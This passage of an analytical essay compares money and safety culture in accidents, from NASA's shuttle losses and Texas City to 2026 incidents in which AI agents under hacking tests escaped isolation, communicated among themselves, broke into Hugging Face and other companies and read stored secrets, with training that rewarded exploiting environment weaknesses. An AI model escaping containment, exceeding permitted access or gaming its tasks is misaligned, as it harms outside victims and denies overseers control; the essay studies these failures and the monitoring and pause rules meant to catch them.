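After the *Columbia* accident, Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of NASA's safety organisation. It calculates month by month how quantities such as staffing, schedule pressure and risk affect one another. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simplest version. In it, successful launches raise expectations and make managers complacent, and complacency and budget cuts both reduce safety work. Accidents usually take years to follow, so the cuts appear harmless and managers make more. The researchers concluded that an organisation should examine its safety most carefully when it seems to be doing well.

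Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, used a more detailed version of the model to test an independent technical authority like the one the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had proposed. Simulated risk was lower with the authority than without it, but it still rose over time as the shuttles aged and people became complacent. The researchers had assumed that the authority would have respected leaders and more power, and that staff would report problems to it without fear. The lower risk follows from these assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real authority would work.

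The simulations are more useful for showing how such an authority might fail. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues ran the model 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it had too few resources, staff or supporters and lost credibility. Accidents then brought more money for safety, but the authority no longer had enough influence to reduce risk, and overworked staff issued waivers to keep the shuttle flying. The researchers chose the range of assumptions, so the real chance of success could be very different from three-quarters.

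In 2007 the group modelled Constellation, the programme to replace the shuttle, with help from 44 NASA employees. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, report several tests that bear on money and authority:

- **Resources:** They compared a project that had 20 per cent more resources than planned and less work to do with one that had 20 per cent fewer resources and more work. The better-supplied project finished sooner and produced a safer spacecraft. Because the workload changed too, the test shows the value of slack, not of money alone.
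- **Schedule pressure:** Pressing hard to meet the schedule changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but made the spacecraft much less safe. Giving priority to safety work reduced costs, because engineers had to redo fewer designs.
- **Authority:** Giving safety analysts more power and status greatly improved safety and caused only slight delays and extra costs.

"Safety" here is an index of how well the project carried out and used its safety analyses, not a predicted accident rate, so it is unsurprising that more attention to safety work improved the index. The researchers advise users to focus more on the patterns than on the numbers.

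### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how money and culture can combine. Suppose 100 new hazards arise in an organisation each month. The number that staff deal with equals their capacity, which depends on the budget, multiplied by the share of their time that managers protect from schedule pressure.

| Situation | Capacity | Share protected | Hazards cleared a month | Backlog after a year |
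|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough of both | 120 | 95% | 114 | 0 |
| Budget cut by a quarter | 90 | 95% | 85.5 | 174 |
| Full budget, high schedule pressure | 120 | 70% | 84 | 192 |
| Budget cut and high schedule pressure | 90 | 70% | 63 | 444 |
| Budget cut, all time protected | 90 | 100% | 90 | 120 |
| Larger budget, high schedule pressure | 143 | 70% | 100 | 0 |

On their own, the budget cut and the schedule pressure do almost the same damage. Together they leave a backlog of 444 hazards, and reversing only one of them would still leave more than 170. An organisation with both problems could double its safety culture training or restore its old budget, and its backlog would still grow every month.

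Because capacity is multiplied by the share of staff time that managers protect for safety work, each has a minimum. With a capacity of 90, staff cannot keep up with 100 new hazards even if nobody interrupts them. With a capacity of 120, managers have to protect at least 83 per cent of staff time. More money can make up for some schedule pressure, but if managers protect only 70 per cent, the organisation needs a capacity of about 143, nearly a fifth more than 120. This assumes that new staff spend as much of their time on safety work as the existing staff do, which is doubtful if managers hired them to meet a deadline.

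In a real organisation the two factors would also affect each other. Repenning and Sterman's model suggests that a growing backlog would lead to breakdowns and delays, which would increase schedule pressure and leave even less time for safety.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

An investigator who found about 180 neglected hazards after an accident could not tell from the backlog alone whether a budget cut or schedule pressure was responsible. The investigator would also need to know how many people the organisation employed on safety and how they spent their time.

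Hindsight bias makes this harder. To someone who knows that foam destroyed *Columbia*, every earlier email about foam looks like an obvious warning, but managers received those emails among messages about many other problems. Broken rules can also mislead investigators. Rasmussen points out that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can disrupt their offices by working to rule. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule, but needs to know how often people broke it when nothing went wrong. Overfilling the tower at Texas City was routine, so it does not by itself explain why one start-up ended in an explosion.

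Accident investigators also mostly study failures. Finding that an organisation had cut its budget before an accident means little if similar organisations made the same cuts and had no accident. Most of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired seamanship certificates in 2017, but only two ships had fatal collisions. Anyone who read only about those two would overestimate how often ships with expired certificates collide.

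### Methods that shape the answer

An investigator's method also affects which causes are found. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight were based on complex but linear models of how causes lead to an accident, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes that investigators found reflected these assumptions, and then became the list of things to fix. Money is not a separate heading, so an investigator using such a manual might record a budget cut as an organisational failing or not record it at all.

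The two accounts of the Texas City explosion differed partly for this reason. BP's investigators named causes at the refinery, while the Chemical Safety Board also examined decisions by senior executives and gave more weight to cost-cutting.

Recommendations are an even less reliable guide to causes. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) describes cognitive and political biases that keep an inquiry's remedies from matching its findings. A board that cannot increase an agency's budget may prefer to recommend new procedures, even if it thinks the agency is short of money.

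### Explanations that fit everything

After an accident, people can use "culture" to explain almost any behaviour. They can say it discouraged objections if there were none, or led people to ignore any that were made. Investigators blamed operators at Texas City for departing from procedures, while Vaughan blamed NASA's engineers for trusting their procedures too much. Leveson and colleagues include reporting lines, procedures, training and individual skill in safety culture, so their definition has the same problem as the IAEA panel's. A claim about culture is more useful if it specifies a particular habit, such as demanding proof of danger before agreeing to a delay.

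A claim of "underfunding" has a similar weakness. After an accident, people can usually think of a precaution that more money would have bought, and even the richest company turns down some requests. The claim therefore needs a standard of comparison, such as the Navy's studies of how many sailors each ship needed. Spending by similar organisations can be a misleading standard, as the high maintenance costs at Texas City and Du Pont show. Better evidence is a request for a specific precaution that managers refused because of its cost, as they did repeatedly with the inspection openings at Davis-Besse.

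A careful report can still establish what happened in one accident, what people knew and what they refused to pay for. It can also disprove a general claim. For example, Boeing's accounts are enough to show that a rich company can build a dangerous aircraft.

### The cases compared

The table includes the Navy's submarine force, which has had no such failure since it began certifying submarines, and Davis-Besse, where workers found the damage before an accident.

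| Case | Money in the whole organisation | Money where the failure began | Cost of the missed precaution | Earlier warnings | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Challenger* | About $7.6 billion in 1985 | Fewer safety staff, too few spare parts | Tests of the seals in the cold, or a delayed launch | Near-failure after a cold spell in 1985; engineers' objections | Managers; no safety officer took part |
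| NASA, *Columbia* | Down 13% from 1993 to 2002 | Shuttle budget down by a third | Little for photographs, but possible delays | Foam losses since 1983 | Managers also responsible for the next launch |
| BP, Texas City | Refinery made over $1 billion in 2004 | Deep cuts; one operator for three units | Little for a gauge or moving trailers; millions for a flare | Staff survey and safety plan, both in 2005 | Managers with bonuses tied mainly to costs |
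| BP, *Deepwater Horizon* | Profitable company | Well $58 million over budget | A call to shore; time for another test | Abnormal pressure that day | BP's managers on the rig |
| Boeing, 737 MAX | $57 billion to shareholders, 2013–18 | Reduced testing; refused request for an airspeed check | Up to almost $400 million to one airline, and perhaps lost orders | Test pilot's slow response in 2012 | Boeing staff acting for the FAA, many under pressure; the FAA |
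| Boeing, door plug | Losses every year, 2019–23 | Loss of experienced workers | Clear instructions and slower production | Ten years of compliance problems | Inspectors, but nobody called them |
| Navy, 2017 collisions | Fewer ships, about as many deployed | Small crews, no protected training time | Fewer missions | Auditors' reports since 2015 | Captains who felt unable to refuse; commanders who needed the ships |
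| Davis-Besse | Unclear | Engineering budget down almost 60% in ten years | Inspection openings; a longer shutdown | Film of acid on the lid in 2000 | Managers paid more for production; the regulator, which allowed a delay |
| Navy submarines | Falling budget in the 1990s | Difficulty keeping engineers | None missed, as far as is known | Audits found complacency in the 1980s | Any of three separate offices |

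An organisation-wide shortage of money or staff is a plausible cause of some of these failures, especially the Navy's collisions, but not of the failures at BP or the MAX crashes. More often, money or staff were short in the part of the organisation where the failure began. However, investigators look hardest there, and they might find similar shortages in departments where nothing went wrong if they looked as closely.

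The missed precaution would often have taken more time than money, so a larger budget with the same deadline might have changed little in those cases. Warnings also preceded every failure, but this is weaker evidence of complacency than it seems, because large organisations receive many warnings that are not followed by a failure.

The failures differ most strikingly from the submarine force in who could stop the work. In most of the failures, the people with that power were responsible for the schedule or depended on those who were. The submarine force gave it to separate offices and employed enough engineers and auditors to use it. Leveson's simulations suggest that this level of staffing is necessary. But the contrast rests largely on one programme, which dealt with a hazard that inspectors can check and document. A better test would compare many organisations that gave an independent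 office this power with similar ones that did not, and none of the studies of airlines, factories or hospitals did that.

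## OpenAI: from the 2023 compute pledge to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed a safety research team called Superalignment in July 2023, three years before the company's worst accident. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models on expensive chips, so even a well-staffed team can do little without computing power.

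Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing about six people who knew the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

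OpenAI could probably have kept its promise, because it had pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had "secured" by mid-2023, not of what it acquired later. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant already in use, a fifth of the 2023 figure was about 7 per cent of capacity in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. The Superalignment team was short of computing power because OpenAI's leaders preferred to use it elsewhere, much as BP's executives had chosen how much money to leave at Texas City.

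More safety staff left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of those working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about such risks, though he could not speak for everyone who had resigned.

OpenAI did spend more on some kinds of protection. By 2025 it was "aggressively" expanding its security staff, according to a person close to the security team quoted by OODA Loop, mainly to stop rivals or foreign governments from stealing its technology. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping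 up with competitors than about security.

### Six warnings

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, so they could take many steps without a person directing each one. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never planned to release, did most of the damage.

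Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The staff emails come from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees email executives that nobody is monitoring tests of new models properly | Executives reply that tests must go ahead quickly so that the models come out on time |
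| Late May | An internal team sees agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response remain unaware of the communication in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that someone has taken control of it | Staff rebuild the service, and testing resumes on 7 July |
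| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe |
| 19 July | The security tool raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the tests the same day |

The employees' emails, which The New York Times saw, are the best evidence about OpenAI's managers because the employees wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would end. The newspaper paraphrased the executives' reply, so the exact words may have been less blunt. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took any security concern seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

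In late May and on 27 June, some staff knew the facts but did not get the tests stopped. Those who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand what this communication meant. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

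The on-call staff may have had an understandable reason for letting the test run. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so they could have taken an alert about suspicious behaviour as a sign that the test was working. Their decision is also hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders had found that the internal service was under someone else's control. They had blocked the route used to take it over, reported the flaw to the software's maker and removed a shared password from new tests. These repairs were sensible but did not address the models' tendency to look for a way out. NASA had made a similar mistake when it closed its inquiry into lost foam because technicians had repaired the shuttle. The agents reached the internet again by another route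 within about a day of the restart and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

OpenAI knew none of this until after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week. When another alert came on 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

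### An inquiry with a narrow window

Outsiders have examined the breach much more closely than the warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to review only the models' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Their review left out the observation in May, the alert in June and the discovery on 5 July. According to Forlini, they counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another and 70,000 messages, so a monitor would have had plenty to find.

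OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of the earlier weeks and limited it to technical lessons. It said it was separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. BP's own inquiry into Texas City had been similarly narrow. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be guarded. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and 15 states had told it to preserve documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

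OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. Security advisers at IANS Research found significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

### The monitor that wasn't watching

Many current models reason in text before they act, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. Before the breach, it used them mainly on models writing code for its own staff, and much less during training and testing. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

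This is a serious admission, but the version of the system available in early July might have done worse than the August version. By August, OpenAI had expanded the system, and its engineers had just spent weeks studying the incident. An extra alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June.

OpenAI's explanation for switching off other protections is reasonable. It wanted to know the most its models could do, so it removed the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But a monitor that only reads and reports would not have affected the results, so even the strongest case for running the tests does not justify leaving them unmonitored.

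The test's creators had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that 198 of them had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Removing them would have taken little effort, but an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and researchers need hard tasks to measure better models.

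Training had made the problem worse. When a model's proper tools failed, it sometimes finished the task by exploiting a weakness in its surroundings, and the training system rewarded it for the result. OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common during at least one training run. It said the scale of its training made it hard to ensure that every task could be solved as intended. This difficulty is partly due to limited resources, since more people could check more tasks, but it also results from OpenAI's decision to train at that scale.

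### What OpenAI could afford

OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and it had recently completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion. But in the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion.

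A company with such losses depends on investors and has to keep growing to satisfy them. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. ETV Bharat attributes much of the growth in revenue to GPT-5.6. OpenAI released that model in early or mid-July, around the time of the breach. The timing fits the executives' reported concern with release dates, though it is unclear which models they had in mind.

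OpenAI could have afforded the missing precautions despite its losses. Automated monitors use computing power, and OpenAI has not published what they cost. But in some of these tests it let the models reason for far longer than its customers can pay for, and having another program read that reasoning would probably have added only modestly to the cost. Keeping the tests switched off after 5 July would have delayed the work but cost almost no money.

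Two smaller cases suggest that attitude mattered as well as money. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. According to DT Next, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, and the reward was $500. A staff shortage could explain the delay in the second case, but not Stuckey's first reply to Hacktron.

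### Safety staff before and after the breach

On 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, news broke that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging safety with research under one vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes a single executive in charge of both. The merger came too late to have caused the breach. It may bring safety specialists closer to the experiments, but it makes one person responsible for both progress and caution, which the Navy keeps separate for its submarines.

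Something similar was already true of security. Employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. As president, Brockman also had to care about release dates.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* dates the break-up to the end of July, after the breach, and links it to the planned share sale. Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

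OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) treats the matter as disputed. Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they mostly disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Neither gives staff numbers or budgets, which would be better evidence of a cut.

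### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 major launches, and he helped draft its rules for assessing catastrophic risks. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson mainly criticised the company's habit of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he traced the habit to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence, and to what he called "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Such optimism is close to complacency. He wanted AI companies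 to learn from nuclear power and aviation.

He also complained of production pressure, writing that OpenAI was not taking enough care as "the company sprints from one launch to the next." Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought this pace made it almost impossible to change the company from inside. The published accounts of his essay hardly mention money.

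Robinson is a valuable witness because he knew how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he published his criticism after the breach, which makes it weaker evidence than an essay written in June would have been. His criticism also fits the products OpenAI released better than it fits the unreleased prototype.

OpenAI did not reply directly to his point about culture. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, its spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". OpenAI also promised more work with outside evaluators and faster monitoring.

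### New rules and another failure

OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It brought people from across the company into the response, hired outside investigators and began rebuilding the research network with several independent barriers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that OpenAI had also delayed its next model, Astra.

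The plan OpenAI published that month extends monitoring to training and testing, and the company aims eventually to cover every model that can use tools. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

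The 30-minute rule could matter more than the monitors. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule it would have to stop unless staff could show the alarm was false, which reverses the burden of proof that the engineers at Thiokol and NASA could not meet. OpenAI also promised to specify who decides when to pause and restart work, which suggests this had been unclear. But the responders still work for a company with launch dates to meet, and the rule will be weak if managers criticise them for pausing too often.

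In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new protections and reached the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. The protections may have failed because capable models are difficult to contain and because two months was too short to rebuild a large research network. Indifference is a poor explanation, since the company by then had strong reason to take the danger seriously.

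This time OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes training as still paused in early October. Earlier in the year, employees with similar concerns had been told that the tests must keep to schedule. OpenAI did not need a larger budget to respond differently, although subpoenas and public attention had made keeping to schedule much riskier for the company. The new caution may fade, as NASA's did after *Challenger*.

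### Whether money or culture explains the breach

Several facts support a shortage of resources as the explanation, at least for how the failure began. The Superalignment team did not get the computing power it was promised. Research lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used for coding, and responders had no tool for halting a whole type of test at once. OpenAI also found that recognising such behaviour requires specialists in alignment (making models act as people intend) as well as security, and an on-call security team may not have had alignment specialists. Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, described a research lab that had grown "at a blistering pace over four years". A company growing that fast can run short of experienced people even when it can pay for them.

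But OpenAI had chosen where to put its chips and staff, and extra money would not have changed the most important decisions. The executives who received the emails could have ordered monitoring with existing resources. The staff who handled the alerts on 27 June and 5 July already knew enough to justify keeping the tests off while they investigated.

Pressure to release products on time best explains the executives' reply. It explains the prototype less well, since the prototype had no release date, though OpenAI was also racing its competitors in research. Complacency seems a more likely explanation for the restart on 7 July, since staff treated the problem as solved once the software was repaired. That judgement relies on OpenAI's own account, which does not record what the people who approved the restart knew or discussed.

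Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had also escaped from tests, so OpenAI's own culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, which he said had poor security and sloppy training, but that the other companies were not much better.

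## Anthropic, Google and Meta: test failures and what labs spend on safety

Anthropic's Claude models, like OpenAI's models, broke into outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The first break-in happened in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not learn of any of its models' break-ins until late July. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns founded Anthropic in 2021, and many people regard it as the more careful of the two companies. If a better safety culture prevents accidents, Anthropic should have been less likely than OpenAI to have such accidents.

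### A test that nobody had checked

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the four incidents. In each, Anthropic gave a model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access. The tests ran in an environment that Irregular, an outside company, had built. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access without either company realising it. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran. A third broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

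Either company could have taken simple precautions: checking that the machines were sealed off before the tests began, watching the logs during the tests, or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. Each test run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching would probably have had time to intervene. Anthropic had ended 2025 with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford all three precautions.

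Anthropic started reviewing its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. NASA had likewise found previously missed foam losses on its own film once someone asked it to look. The two victims Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

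The first search missed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which it has engaged to investigate all four incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

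This looks like complacency. Anthropic assumed that its contractor's test was sealed, and the contractor's involvement made it less clear who should check. Production pressure is harder to see here than at OpenAI, where staff had warned executives about unmonitored tests. Anthropic describes no such warning, but the only detailed accounts are its own. METR will be able to interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

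### Security work that missed the tests

Anthropic had put a lot of effort into security before it discovered the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. The programme focused on Anthropic's own systems and included protecting its models and customer data. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote, especially those run by outside partners. For most tests, it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

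The April programme is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up some product development for safety, but the money and staff went to work on other hazards.

A shortage of checking capacity may have contributed in another way. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of simulated tasks, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. Some tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults made its models more willing to do harm to finish a task, but it has not found a single root cause.

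In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after further analysis suggested that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Its first explanation was the more flattering one, but it publicly corrected the account within about six weeks.

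Anthropic now runs a monitor that can block a suspicious action, end the test and alert a person. It asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems it may attack. Checking before the test starts is similar to the Navy's practice with submarines. These checks would not have prevented a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

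### Grades for published policies

By September, Google and Meta had also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. This kind of failure occurred at all four companies, although outside experts rate their safety practices quite differently.

The best-known ratings come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the subjects they knew, with no fixed weights for the headings. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

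| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C− | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | D | F |
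| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The table leaves out two areas, current harms and safety frameworks.

Anthropic's best grade was for information sharing, which has the same weight in the overall score as risk assessment. One of the ten headings in that area is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Publishing more helps outsiders but does not guarantee that a company runs tests safely, just as Boeing's good written procedures did not guarantee good practice.

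The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say, and that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. At least two of Anthropic's incidents had happened by the time it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the experts could not consider failures that the company itself had not discovered. The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as scores on safety benchmarks and how companies treat whistleblowers, but it is mainly useful for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed.

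### Why the incidents cannot rank the labs

The four companies with the highest grades are the same four that disclosed break-ins during tests. The others are not necessarily safer. A company has fewer chances to cause such an incident if its models are less capable or if it rarely tests them for hacking. A company that never searches its records will not find any incidents, and outsiders might not either, since Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing.

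A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests each company ran and how thoroughly it searched them. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that rate means little without equivalent figures from other companies. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it looked again. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same mistake about internet access, so they are closer to one failure of oversight than to four independent ones.

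After the first announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that disclosures by two labs did not establish an industry pattern. Two more companies have since disclosed incidents, which makes it more likely that the leading labs share a weakness. The incidents also show that a good reputation for safety is not enough to prevent such failures, but they can't show whether Anthropic's culture made them rarer.

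### Promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some companies have made them depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but if every company makes that argument, none will stop first.

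Anthropic's assessment of its own risks also had weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on AI research and development and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR made this criticism before the incidents came to light, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review.

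Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Coxon left Anthropic accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation concerns the whole industry and came after the incidents were public, so it does little to explain why nobody checked the tests.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he rejected a general pause,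 partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Outsiders have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins, and that new products kept appearing. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month to protect the model from theft. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds that had to buy the shares that day may have caused some of the rise, but investors clearly did not panic about the delay.

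Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That seems fair, since Anthropic gave up product work in April and training time in November but also dropped a promise that might have required a much longer stop.

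Anthropic's share sale shows the competitive pressure it is under. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft of the prospectus said the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that the public version plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is written to attract investors, so it may understate what managers would do for safety. But the company has told the investors who now own its shares that it needs to keep releasing models.

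### What labs spend on safety

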